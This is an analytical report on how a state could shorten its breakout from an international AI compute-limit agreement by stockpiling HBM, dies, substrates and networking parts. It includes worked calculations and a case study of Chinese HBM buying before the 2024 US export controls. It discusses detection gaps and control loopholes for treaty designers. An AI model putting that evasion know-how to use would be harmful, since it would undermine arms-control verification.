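# Stockpiling memory, substrates and networking parts before leaving an AI agreement

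## What a state needs to turn new chips into a working AI cluster

Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements under which states would limit the computing power they use to train AI systems. Like most arms agreements, the best-developed proposals let members withdraw. A state that planned to leave could prepare while still a member by stockpiling the memory, packaging parts and networking equipment needed to turn bare chips into working computers. Anyone judging or designing such an agreement needs to know how much time the stockpile would save, how long the advantage would last, and whether other members would notice.

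Suppose a state has a chip factory, or fab, that it declared to the other members and that makes permitted products such as phone processors. If the state leaves the agreement and switches the factory to AI chips, it becomes a *repurposed fab*. The fab produces only the silicon. Before the state can train a model, it must also join each chip to memory, mount it, wire it to thousands of others and supply it with power.

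*Breakout time* is the time from a state's decision to stop complying until it has a stated amount of prohibited AI computing capacity running. Work done before the decision does not count towards it, so a state can shorten its breakout time by stockpiling parts beforehand. *Withdrawal notice* is the period a treaty requires between announcing withdrawal and being free of its limits. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends four months, while the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets twelve. If a state cheats instead of giving notice, the others depend on the *response window*, the time they have to act between learning of a breakout and its becoming decisive. A stock may shorten the response window by less than it shortens breakout time, since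 other states may see the stock growing and react early.

### From wafer to accelerator

The fab delivers wafers, discs of silicon that each carry dozens of large processors. According to Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages*, a wafer goes through thousands of processing steps over several weeks, and that is only the first half of manufacturing. The second half, assembly and test, starts with dicing, in which a machine cuts the wafer into *dies*, or unpackaged pieces of processed silicon. Dicing machines, many of them from the Japanese firm Disco, are used throughout the chip industry, so a state with a fab will probably have access to some.

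The dies from this fab are logic dies, which do the arithmetic and need memory close by. *High-bandwidth memory* (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked vertically and mounted beside the processor in the same package. Each finished unit is called a *stack*. An *accelerator* is a packaged AI chip with one or more logic dies and several HBM stacks. Huawei's Ascend 910C has eight stacks. Tiny vertical wires run through the layers of each stack to a separate die at the bottom, which handles the traffic with the processor. Because the stack and the processor are so close, they can exchange data over far more parallel channels than a circuit board allows. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip and describes processors sitting idle when memory is too slow to supply them with data. A state short of good HBM can use an older generation, but then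 every accelerator it builds performs worse.

SK hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron make nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research put their shares of world revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50, 33 and 18 per cent respectively, according to Jie (2026), *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*. Samsung may have taken the lead since. The investment bank Bernstein used export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, according to 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, in the Korean outlet iNews24. In February 2026 China's CXMT was making second-generation HBM and reportedly developing the third generation, which AI Frontiers placed three to four years behind the leaders.

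HBM was first used in a gaming graphics card in 2015, but AI chips now absorb almost all of it, so a large buyer can cite few other uses. However, HBM is made from stacked DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and servers, and manufacturers can move capacity between the two products. When SK hynix's newest HBM fell behind schedule in 2026, the company shifted part of its capacity to ordinary DRAM, according to the market researcher TrendForce. A state with an advanced memory plant could presumably switch from ordinary DRAM to HBM after a withdrawal, which would make the plant a second kind of repurposed fab.

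Next the packaging plant has to join logic and memory. The wiring on an ordinary package is too coarse for the traffic between them, so the plant places both on an interposer, a slab of silicon with much denser wiring. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes most of the world's advanced logic, calls its version CoWoS, for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. The technical paper *Cost-Aware cHBM-Array Accelerator for LLM Decoding* (2026) notes that large interposers push up the cost of packaging. At the end of 2024 the analyst Ray Wang wrote in *Export Controls and HBM* that TSMC had about 90 per cent of CoWoS capacity. He thought the Chinese packagers JCET and Tongfu had something similar, though he could not tell how well it worked. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, still saw no alternative to TSMC at comparable scale or yield. Some high-end server and network chips also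 use this kind of packaging, but AI drives the demand.

Unlike everything else in the sequence, packaging is a process, so a state cannot stockpile it. The state can build packaging lines in advance, or it can package chips in advance, but packaged chips are accelerators, which an agreement would count.

The interposer then goes onto a *package substrate*, the layered board inside a chip package that connects the silicon to the circuit board. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, describes a typical one as a copper-clad laminate core with many thin layers on both sides, which spread signals and power across the package. Unimicron of Taiwan and Ibiden of Japan are among the main makers. Substrates are also used very widely outside AI. Flora Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, lists ordinary central processors and custom chips alongside graphics processors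 as sources of demand. A substrate fits only the package it was designed for, so a state building a stockpile must already know which chip it is going to make.

Substrate makers themselves depend on a few suppliers. The Japanese company Ajinomoto has over 95 per cent of the market for ABF, the insulating film between a substrate's layers, and China makes less than 5 per cent of the ABF it needs, according to James (2026), *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*. Another Japanese company, Nittobo, makes a glass cloth that keeps packages from warping in the heat. It plans to expand to 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity, but only by fiscal 2029, according to Li (2026), *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*. AsiaAI.FYI's *Unimicron's Japan Supply Race* (2026) reports that Unimicron's chairman has complained of shortages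 of both substrates and the materials used to make them.

The last step is testing, on machines from firms such as Advantest and Teradyne that serve every branch of the chip industry. Some packages fail, and the good memory in them is usually lost. AI Frontiers assumes that 70% of packaged chips work in Chinese production. At that rate, a stockpile of memory supports 30% fewer working accelerators than it would with perfect packaging. A state that wants 100,000 accelerators with eight stacks each needs about 1.14 million stacks instead of 800,000.

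### From accelerator to cluster

Manufacturers mount tested accelerators on circuit boards with ordinary processors, power converters and other supporting chips, then install the boards in servers and racks. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as Nvidia's contractors, citing Nvidia's annual report. The wider electronics industry does similar work for laptops and ordinary servers, and the supporting chips come from older fabs that also supply carmakers and factories. A state with a large electronics industry is unlikely to get stuck at this step.

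Networking is harder. Developers train a large model by splitting the work across thousands of accelerators, which must constantly exchange results. *AI+HW 2035* (2026) points out that at this scale, the delay and bandwidth between chips become the dominant limits. Switch chips direct the traffic. Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell and Cisco design them, and every large data centre needs them, whether or not it runs AI. Between racks, data mostly travels as light over fibre. An *optical transceiver* is a module that converts the chips' electrical signals to light and back. Nvidia now sells switches with the optics inside the switch package, but plug-in transceivers will remain the usual choice for some years, according to 李's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *从光模块到光传输，AI竞赛为何离不开中国供应链？* (2026).

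China is in a much stronger position in transceivers than in memory. Seven of the ten largest transceiver makers are Chinese, with Innolight and Eoptolink in first and second place. The Chinese firms still rely on Marvell and Broadcom for signal-processing chips, and on foreign firms such as Coherent and Lumentum for the best lasers. TrendForce expects Broadcom, Lumentum and Sumitomo Electric to hold 55 per cent of the market for the main laser types in 2026 (Semiconductor Today, *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers*). The lasers require indium phosphide, a semiconductor that emits light where silicon cannot. It was still in short supply in late November, according to *Inside the indium phosphide squeeze and the optical boom* (Uko, 2026).

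Telecom companies also buy transceivers, so the part has a legitimate use outside AI, but they buy far fewer than AI companies do. Lumentum's chief executive said that telecom customers order lasers by the hundred, while Nvidia and the big cloud companies order them by the hundred million, as quoted by 许 in *InP短缺将比内存更严峻”！Lumentum、SemiAnalysis警告：光互联成AI新瓶颈*. He was making a rhetorical point and the numbers are surely loose. Still, a state that claimed to be buying a training cluster's worth of fast transceivers for its phone network would have to explain why it needed so many, so ordinary cloud computing would be a better excuse.

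The last requirement is a building with power and cooling. Transformers, generators and chillers are used throughout industry, but getting enough of them into one place is difficult. Finke cites twelve months as the fastest planned build time for a gigawatt-scale data centre, and about four months as the build time of the quickest frontier facility to date. A state that already runs declared data centres for permitted work could clear space in them and save much of that time. If it builds new ones, satellites may detect them. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite surveillance reliable for sites above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100-class accelerators), which can be identified by their cooling equipment.

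### What a state could store

At any given time, one input, the *binding constraint*, limits how many accelerators the state can finish and switch on. Adding more of any other input does not raise that number. Stockpiled HBM, for example, is of little use to a state whose packaging lines are already full. The value of a stockpile therefore depends on what it contains and what the state lacks. The state might store four different things.

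| Stock | Examples | Work left before the state has a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | ABF film, glass cloth, indium phosphide | Making the parts and the logic dies, then packaging, testing, networking and installation |
| Die bank (a store of finished but unpackaged dies) | Logic dies without memory | Obtaining HBM and substrates, then packaging, testing, networking and installation |
| Finished parts | HBM stacks, substrates, switch chips, transceivers | Making the logic dies, then packaging, testing and installation |
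| Complete accelerators | Packaged and tested AI chips | Networking and installation |

Raw materials save the least time, and they help only a state that has the factories to use them. A state that held both a die bank and a stock of finished parts could make its first batch of accelerators without waiting for the repurposed fab, which it would need only for later batches. Complete accelerators save the most time, but finding and registering them is the top priority of every serious proposal.

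The main reason to store parts is that an agreement limiting only finished chips would not count a loose stack of memory, which performs no calculations. Scher and colleagues make a similar distinction between "AI chips" and "AI hardware", a wider class that includes networking, power and cooling equipment, though they would also monitor HBM production. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scheme in which firms document the transfer and storage of components throughout the supply chain, which would make a stock of parts much harder to hide.

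A state also has a commercial reason to buy these parts before it leaves an agreement. The leading makers of HBM, film and lasers are in a handful of countries, and a state that leaves can expect those countries to stop selling to it. Buying ahead is common enough in 2026 that it need not look suspicious. Flora Wang (2026) reports in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that Nvidia, AMD and the large cloud companies have reserved substrate capacity through 2028. But if an agreement limited AI chips, demand for HBM and fast transceivers would probably fall a long way. Suppliers could then fill a large order more easily, but the order would look more suspicious.

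No such agreement is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the one they propose does not yet exist. No one has settled how long a breakout would take, either. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists breakout time as an open question. Its specific questions include how long China or North Korea would need to produce an H100-class chip from various starting points, and how long breakout time ought to be.

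The evidence is therefore indirect. Production times allow a rough calculation. Chinese companies reportedly bought millions of HBM stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and market data from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what happened as they used them. Other evidence includes cases of buyers who obtained logic dies through intermediaries, engineering data on how well parts keep in storage, the record of earlier arms agreements, and the texts of draft AI agreements. The Chinese purchases are the closest comparison, but the difference is large because those companies were preparing for a supplier to cut them off, and no treaty required them to limit their stockpiles or disclose them.

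## Calculating how much a stock of parts shortens breakout

If a state has dies for 50,000 accelerators but memory for only 30,000, memory is the binding constraint. The state can package 30,000 at most, and some of those will fail. In general, the number of working accelerators by time t is

A(t) = y × the smallest, over all inputs i, of (Sᵢ + Dᵢ(t)) / nᵢ

where y is the packaging yield (the share of packages that work), Sᵢ is the stock of input i at the start, Dᵢ(t) is the total delivered since then, and nᵢ is the number of units in one accelerator. Economists call this a Leontief or fixed-proportions production function. The name used here is the *minimum rule*.

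The research organisation Epoch AI does almost the same calculation in reverse to estimate how many parts the big American chip designers use. It multiplies the number of accelerators produced by the number of parts in each, then divides by the packaging yield. For logic wafers, it also divides by the share of dies that work. The example below skips that step because it counts only working dies.

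### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A state wants 100,000 working accelerators, each with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, like Huawei's Ascend 910C. At a packaging yield of 70 per cent, it must start about 143,000 packages, which takes 286,000 good dies and the 1.14 million stacks calculated earlier. Month 0 is the day it decides to stop complying. It switches its fab to AI chips at once, and from month 4 the fab delivers 50,000 good dies a month. The state has enough dies 5.7 months later, at month 9.7.

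Suppose the state already has a memory line that makes 100,000 stacks a month. The dies would be ready at month 9.7, but the line alone would not supply enough memory until month 11.4, so without a stock the state would wait 1.7 months. The line would have made about 971,000 stacks by month 9.7, so storing another 171,000, only 15 per cent of the total requirement, would remove the wait. Storing more would save no time, because the fab would not yet have made the dies to go with the extra stacks.

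A stock saves much more time if the memory line starts only in month 12, perhaps because the state used to import its memory and has to convert a plant. Without a stock, the state would reach 100,000 accelerators at month 23.4. With all 1.14 million stacks in storage, it would still get there at month 9.7, 13.7 months sooner.

A smaller stock would also help, but how much depends on how many accelerators the state wants. Half the stock, 571,000 stacks, brings the 100,000th accelerator forward by only 5.7 months, to month 17.7, but it brings the 50,000th forward by almost 11 months, to month 6.9. If 50,000 accelerators are enough to worry the other members, they should care about the 11-month gain.

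A higher target also makes a larger stock useful. For 200,000 accelerators, the state with a running memory line would have enough dies at month 15.4 but not enough memory until month 22.9. It could use 743,000 stored stacks, which would save it 7.4 months. Doubling the target more than quadrupled the useful stock because the memory line's four-month head start over the fab matters less in a longer programme. Inspectors who find more memory than a state seems able to use should therefore consider that it may be planning a bigger cluster than they assumed.

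### Adding a die bank

If the state with the running memory line had stored dies instead of memory, it would save no time, since it would still be short of memory until month 11.4. If it had stored both, it could start packaging in month 0, and the packaging lines would become the binding constraint.

In the example so far, the state needs packaging lines that can start 25,000 packages a month to keep up with the fab, and at that rate 143,000 packages take 5.7 months. The state would need 200,000 stored dies to cover the four months before the fab delivers, and 571,000 stored stacks to supplement the memory line. The two stocks together save 5.7 months, while the memory alone saves 1.7 months and the dies alone save nothing. An agreement that reliably limited stored memory would therefore also prevent this state from saving time by storing dies.

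The minimum rule treats packaging capacity too simply, because unused capacity can't be saved for later months the way dies can (apart from losses in storage). Suppose the lines can start only 20,000 packages a month and the state has no die bank. The lines sit idle until month 4, and then need until month 11.1 to start 143,000 packages, however much memory is in the warehouse. In this case, the memory stock saves about nine days instead of 1.7 months.

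The state could build more packaging lines before it leaves. With capacity for 50,000 package starts a month, it could complete all 143,000 by month 2.9, provided it had stored all the dies and about 857,000 memory stacks. But the accelerators also need a building with power. If that is not ready until month 8, the state saves 3.4 months whether packaging finishes in month 2.9 or month 5.7.

A shortage of networking parts can also limit the size of a training run. If the state has 100,000 accelerators but only enough switches and transceivers for 60,000, the other 40,000 cannot join the run. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) believe that Huawei has been stockpiling the switches that link the accelerators in its large systems, which suggests that the company sees networking as a possible bottleneck.

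It is hard to predict years ahead which input will run short. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging limited the supply of American AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Over a year, TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity from about 39,000 to 66,000 wafers a month, and memory became the main limit. By March 2026, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, thought the biggest shortage was in advanced logic wafers, with memory close behind. They saw no point in TSMC adding packaging lines for wafers it could not make.

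These shortages occurred in a fast-growing market, and a state leaving an agreement would face its own. But if the binding constraint can change twice in 18 months, a state that stores only memory risks running short of something else. Storing some of everything would be safer, but it would also give inspectors more to find.

### How long a stock lasts

Suppose the state wants to make R working accelerators a month. It uses nR/y units of a part each month, and new supply brings in d units. The stock shrinks by the difference, so it lasts

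T = S / (nR/y − d)

months. If new supply covers the whole need, the stock never runs out. Otherwise output falls to yd/n accelerators a month once the stock is gone, assuming that the same part is still the binding constraint.

In the example, 50,000 dies a month are enough for 25,000 packages, of which 17,500 work. Those packages use 200,000 stacks a month. With no new memory, a stock of 1.14 million lasts 5.7 months, and then production stops. With a memory line making 100,000 stacks a month, the stock lasts 11.4 months, and then output halves to 8,750. (If the memory line was running while the state waited for its first dies, it would have built up another 400,000 stacks, enough for four more months.)

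A fab with twice the output, 100,000 dies a month, would drain the stock three times as fast. The state would need 400,000 stacks a month, but the memory line would still make only 100,000, so the stock would last 3.8 months instead of 11.4.

The stock yields yS/n extra accelerators, here 100,000, however quickly the state uses it. The memory line produces enough for 105,000 accelerators every year. A stock therefore gives the state a faster start but, unlike a memory plant, doesn't raise its lasting rate of output.

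With its memory line running and no stock, the state would have 210,000 accelerators by month 24 and 420,000 by month 48. A stock of 1.14 million memory stacks would add 100,000 accelerators to each total, raising them to 310,000 and 520,000. This is an increase of 48 per cent at month 24 and 24 per cent at month 48.

The lead eventually disappears because AI chips last only a few years. For the same reason, Scher and colleagues expect chip sales to have a relatively short-term effect on a country's AI capacity. They worry more about a state that joins the agreement, builds up a chip supply chain and then withdraws, since its factories could go on making chips for many years. This is a good reason to watch factories more closely than warehouses, but warehouses still pose a risk because a state that needs only one large training run may not care what its output will be two years later.

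The state would need roughly three or four times the stock in the example to keep its logic fab fully supplied until it had built a memory plant. The economic model *GATE* (2025) cites a survey of 635 fab projects from 1990 to 2020, which took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, depending on the region. If the state started building the plant in month 0 and had no other memory, it would need 3 to 4.5 million stacks to supply the logic fab from month 4 until the plant opened. It could make a smaller stock last by producing fewer accelerators a month, but it would then lose part of the faster start that the stock was meant to provide.

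### Comparing the assumptions with published figures

**Time in the fab.** Chipmakers build a chip in layers, printing each one through a patterned plate called a mask. When 7-nanometre production was new, Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times* reported that an average fab took 1 to 1.5 days per layer and that a 7-nanometre chip was expected to have 80 to 85 layers. A chip would therefore take 80 to 128 days, so month 4 is about right for the first dies from an average fab that already knew the process.

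A repurposed fab might well be slower. Cycle times are longest when a process is new, and wafers spend much of the time queuing for machines. A state could shorten the queues by starting fewer wafers, but then it would get fewer dies. It would also need a set of masks for the AI chip, though it could make those before leaving the agreement.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. The TSMC figure looks too low. Processing the wafer should take at least 80 days, and Epoch AI assumes another ten weeks between a finished wafer and a shipped accelerator, for a total of about five months. The SMIC estimate may be just as rough.

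If it is correct, and packaging and testing take two of the eight months, SMIC's first dies would come out in month 6. The state in the example would then have enough dies at month 11.7, slightly after its running memory line had made enough stacks, so a memory stock would save it no time.

The fab in the example is also small. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that SMIC got about 16 fully working Ascend dies from each wafer in early 2025. At that rate, 50,000 good dies take about 3,100 wafers a month, or 6 per cent of the 7-nanometre capacity that SMIC was aiming for by the end of that year. A state with a similar industry could switch far more capacity than this to making such dies. If it doubled the supply of dies, it would have enough of them by month 6.9, and a memory stock would then save 4.6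 months, as long as the packaging lines kept up.

The example leaves out the time needed to assemble and test each package, which Epoch AI puts at about eight weeks. Including it would make every date later by the same amount, so the time saved by stockpiling would not change. But even a state with every part in storage would wait about two months for its first accelerators.

Estimates of packaging yield for the Ascend 910C are fairly close together. AI Frontiers assumes 70 per cent for Chinese production, which is the figure used here. Industry sources told CSIS that roughly 75 per cent survived packaging, and Epoch AI uses 80 per cent in its analysis of Huawei's production. TSMC's yield is much higher, at 95 to 99 per cent for the more mature version of its CoWoS process.

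Raising the packaging yield from 70 to 95 per cent cuts the number of memory stacks the state needs by about a quarter, from 1.14 million to 842,000. If the state has a running memory line, the time saved by a stock falls by a much larger proportion, from 1.7 months to 0.2. This is because each failed package destroys two dies and eight stacks, and in this example the memory line takes twice as long to replace the stacks as the fab takes to replace the dies. A state with a low packaging yield therefore gains more from storing memory.

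Published estimates may also need adjusting for yield. Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million stacks, their figure for all the foreign HBM that China obtained, are enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910C packages. This is 13 million divided by the eight stacks in each package, with no allowance for yield. AI Frontiers gives the same 1.6 million as the number of chips Huawei could manufacture. At a yield of 70 to 80 per cent, 1.1 to 1.3 million of those chips would work.

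New HBM takes more than two quarters from wafer start to final packaging, according to 2024 TrendForce figures in I-Connect007's *2024 HBM Supply Bit Growth Estimated to Reach 260%*. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of an HBM wafer to a finished AI chip. So even a fully equipped plant that switched from ordinary DRAM in month 0 would probably deliver no stacks until about month 6. A plant without the equipment would take longer. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that China's CXMT had not yet built out the tooling to convert its ordinary lines.

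Month 12 is therefore a reasonable guess for a conversion that needs some new equipment. In the example, a full stock saves the state 1.7 months plus the wait for its memory line to start. If the line starts in month 6, the saving is 7.7 months. If the state has to build a plant from scratch, and that takes as long as the projects cited in *GATE*, the saving is 21 to 28 months.

Even these figures assume that the line runs at full speed from its first day. If output rose steadily over a year, the state would need another six months to accumulate the same number of stacks. Real expansions can take longer. Epoch AI cites a forecast in which CXMT devotes 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025, 30,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

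However, a state without HBM might still be able to build accelerators. The minimum rule treats the number of stacks per accelerator as fixed, but a designer can change it. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million Ascend chips Huawei will make in 2026 will use slower memory instead of HBM. These chips have half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, and Huawei designed them for running models, not training them.

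A design change can also make existing stocks useless. The 16-gigabyte stacks that Chinese companies stored in 2024 do not fit Huawei's newest HBM chip, which needs 24-gigabyte stacks. Under the minimum rule, the 16-gigabyte stacks would have to count as a separate input.

**Installation** is the hardest stage to quantify. Finke's build times of four to twelve months cover construction, not the time it takes to get the accelerators working together. Epoch AI calls assembling systems with thousands of chips an under-appreciated challenge, and notes that Nvidia had manufacturing problems with racks of only 72.

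CSIS quotes a chip investor in Beijing who said the bottleneck was now making chips work in a cluster, rather than getting them. Software can cause delays too. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. A stock of parts does not shorten these delays, though practice on a permitted cluster might.

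If, for any of these reasons, the cluster could not run before month 12, a memory stock would save no time for the state with a running memory line, but it would still save 11.4 months for the state whose line starts in month 12.

### Which assumption matters most

The table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the state with a running memory line. The last column shows the most time that any amount of stored memory could save, calculated before rounding.

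| Change to the example | Enough dies (month) | Enough memory without a stock (month) | Most a memory stock can save (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7 | 11.4 | 1.7 |
| Packaging yield of 95% | 8.2 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Packaging yield of 50% | 12.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 |
| First dies in month 6 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 0 |
| 100,000 dies a month | 6.9 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| 200,000 stacks a month | 9.7 | 5.7 | 0 |
| 50,000 stacks a month | 9.7 | 22.9 | 13.1 |
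| Memory line starts in month 6 | 9.7 | 17.4 | 7.7 |
| Memory line starts in month 12 | 9.7 | 23.4 | 13.7 |

How much time the stock saves depends most on the supply of new memory after the state leaves the agreement. If that supply doubles, the stock saves no time, while if it halves or arrives a year late, the stock shortens breakout by more than a year. Within the ranges tested here, packaging yield and the fab's lead time change the time saved by a few months at most, although yield has a large effect on how many memory stacks the state has to store.

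Other members would therefore learn little from the size of a memory stock alone. A million stacks could shorten breakout by a year or more for a state that imports all its memory and has spare packaging lines, but by very little for a state with a large memory plant and a slow logic fab. To estimate the time saved, the other members would need to know what memory plants the state has, how quickly it could convert them, and whether anyone would still sell it memory.

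## The reported Chinese purchase of memory before the December 2024 controls

In 2024 Chinese AI companies relied on imported high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for their accelerators. No Chinese plant was ready to make a replacement, and the United States was preparing to cut off the supply, so many companies stockpiled HBM while they still could.

### How the buying unfolded

Yang, Potkin and Freifeld (2024), in *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs*, reported for Reuters on 6 August that Huawei, the search company Baidu and a number of startups had been buying more HBM from Samsung since early that year. One of their three sources said China had provided about 30 per cent of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. Other buyers included the internet company Tencent and satellite makers. Most of the demand was for HBM2E, an improved second-generation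 HBM that was then two generations behind the most advanced. Huawei used it in its Ascend accelerators. Even then, it was hard to estimate how much memory these companies had in storage.

Samsung was almost the only company that could meet this demand. SK hynix had sold all its HBM for 2024 and nearly all for 2025, and Micron had not sold any to China since 2023. Samsung had failed to enter the supply chain for Western accelerators, and Patel and colleagues think this is why so much of its HBM went to China.

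The buyers knew roughly what was coming. Reuters had reported a week earlier that a package of controls due in August would probably restrict HBM, and Bloomberg obtained a similar leak. The US government didn't act until December, which CSIS compares to debating whether to launch a surprise attack and then attacking without the surprise.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the rule as *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It took effect on 2 December, but exporters of HBM did not have to comply until 31 December. A transitional clause let HBM that was already on its way on 6 January 2025 arrive as late as 3 February. Chinese companies therefore had about four months between the leaks and the rule, and another 29 days before exporters had to comply.

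### What the rule covered

The rule introduced memory bandwidth density, which is the data a stack can move per second divided by its area. Any HBM above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre needed a licence for export to China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security noted that every stack then in production exceeded this limit. The bureau chose density over plain bandwidth because chip designers could otherwise have avoided the control by using more small stacks.

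The rule applied to Samsung and SK hynix, although both are South Korean, because they make their HBM with American equipment. It also covered sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. The Bureau's policy was to presume that it would refuse licences for sales to Chinese buyers.

The rule left two openings. A seller based in the United States or an allied country could export HBM without a licence if the memory's bandwidth density was below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre and the sale met strict conditions. The company that designed the finished chip had to buy the memory itself, distributors could not take part, and the finished chip had to stay below the US performance limits for AI chips. If a Chinese-owned plant did the packaging, it had to return the finished chips to the exporter, and the exporter had to check that they contained as many stacks as it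 had sent. A discrepancy of more than 1 per cent had to be resolved or reported within 60 days. An AI agreement could use the same kind of count to track memory through packaging, although a 1 per cent threshold would allow up to 10,000 stacks in every million to go missing without explanation.

The December 2024 controls also didn't cover HBM stacks already packaged with a processor. These fell under the older controls on finished chips, so companies could legally ship HBM to China if the processor was weak enough. Some traders reportedly did this in 2025.

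Published summaries of the rule disagree about the threshold. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* says the countrywide control begins at 3.3, but in the rule's text the exception ends there. The difference is small in practice, since CSIS also explains that older HBM2 could still go to China under tight restrictions while HBM2E could not. Patel and colleagues write that the controls applied to anything more advanced than HBM2E. That would have left out HBM2E itself, the type Chinese companies were buying, and they would have had little reason to hurry.

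The rule did not limit stocks. A company with a warehouse full of HBM on 31 December could keep and use it without telling anyone how much it had.

### Where the estimates come from

Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Samsung alone had supplied China with 11.4 million memory stacks, including 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million, on which they based their estimate of 1.6 million Ascend 910C packages.

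They present these numbers as SemiAnalysis's own data and cite no shipping records or source inside Samsung. The firm sells research on chip supply chains and may well have sources it cannot name, but outsiders cannot reproduce the calculation.

The description of the total has also changed. In April, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) wrote in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Huawei had stockpiled all 13 million stacks before any ban. By September, the 13 million was described as the total for China as a whole. The later version fits better with the Reuters report, which named several buyers besides Huawei. If the later version is right, Huawei may have had considerably fewer than 13 million stacks.

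Industry sources told CSIS in interviews that Huawei had enough HBM for at least a full year of its expected production, and had bought most of it from Samsung before the controls took effect. CSIS does not say how many stacks this was, and a year's supply could mean very different amounts. CSIS also reports that Huawei held enough logic dies for a million Ascend 910Cs, and packaging that many in a year would take 8 million stacks. But one reported figure put Huawei's annual output at only 200,000 Ascend chips, which would need at most 1.6 million stacks. (Patel and colleagues think this figure is far too low.) The CSIS account is therefore compatible with a stock of 13 million, but also with a much smaller one. The two organisations may also have spoken to some of the same people.

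The research firm TechInsights took apart several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C and found components from Samsung and SK hynix, along with an older type of HBM, according to Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). This is physical evidence that Huawei used foreign memory, but it cannot show how many stacks Huawei had or when it bought them.

The two suppliers have said very little, and both declined to comment to Reuters in August 2024. When Wccftech, a technology news site, covered the SemiAnalysis article in April 2025, a Samsung spokesperson replied that the company "strictly complies" with US export regulations. That could be true even if Samsung had sold all 7 million stacks, as long as it shipped them before the deadline to buyers it could legally supply.

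### Could Samsung have shipped 7 million stacks in a month?

Selling 7 million stacks in one month would have been remarkable. Without them, Samsung's total of 11.4 million falls to 4.4 million. If Samsung sold all 4.4 million to China between January and November 2024, and China took 30 per cent of its HBM throughout, as Reuters reported for the first half of the year, then Samsung sold about 14.7 million stacks to all customers in those eleven months, or 1.3 million a month. On these assumptions, 7 million stacks equal more than five months of its worldwide sales.

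Analysts cited in The Edge Malaysia's *Samsung warns of slow AI chip sales in 1Q* put the Chinese share lower, at about 20 per cent. At that share, 7 million stacks would equal three and a half months of total sales. Both percentages probably refer to revenue. Chinese customers mostly bought an older and presumably cheaper type, so their share of the stacks was probably higher, which would make the December figure even harder to explain.

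Samsung also could not have made the stacks in response to the announcement, because new HBM takes more than two quarters to make. Anything it shipped in December was already in stock or had entered production by about June. Samsung may have had a lot of HBM2E that its other customers no longer wanted, but 7 million stacks would be a very large inventory.

Patel and colleagues may have meant that Samsung exported 7 million stacks over the whole quarter, not in one month. Just after giving the figure for the month, they write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter". Over October to December, 7 million stacks is 2.3 million a month. The same method puts Samsung's total sales in the previous nine months at 1.6 to 2.4 million a month, so it would still have needed to run down stocks or divert memory from other customers, but on a smaller scale. This reading seems more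 likely, and would also mean that much of the buying followed the leaks rather than the formal announcement.

Samsung's accounts do not settle the matter. Samsung reported record memory revenue for the fourth quarter of 2024 and gave higher HBM sales as one reason, but the Asia Business Daily's *Impact of Memory Slump... Samsung Electronics Q4 Semiconductor Operating Profit* reported that HBM had fallen short of expectations. Both could be true if investors had been hoping for sales of Samsung's newest HBM and the company was mostly selling old stock. A large sale of cheap stacks could also easily go unnoticed in the total. Seven million stacks would bring in $700 million for every $100 of the price per stack, which is about 1 trillion won, or 3 per cent of the chip division's revenue of 30.1 trillion won that quarter.

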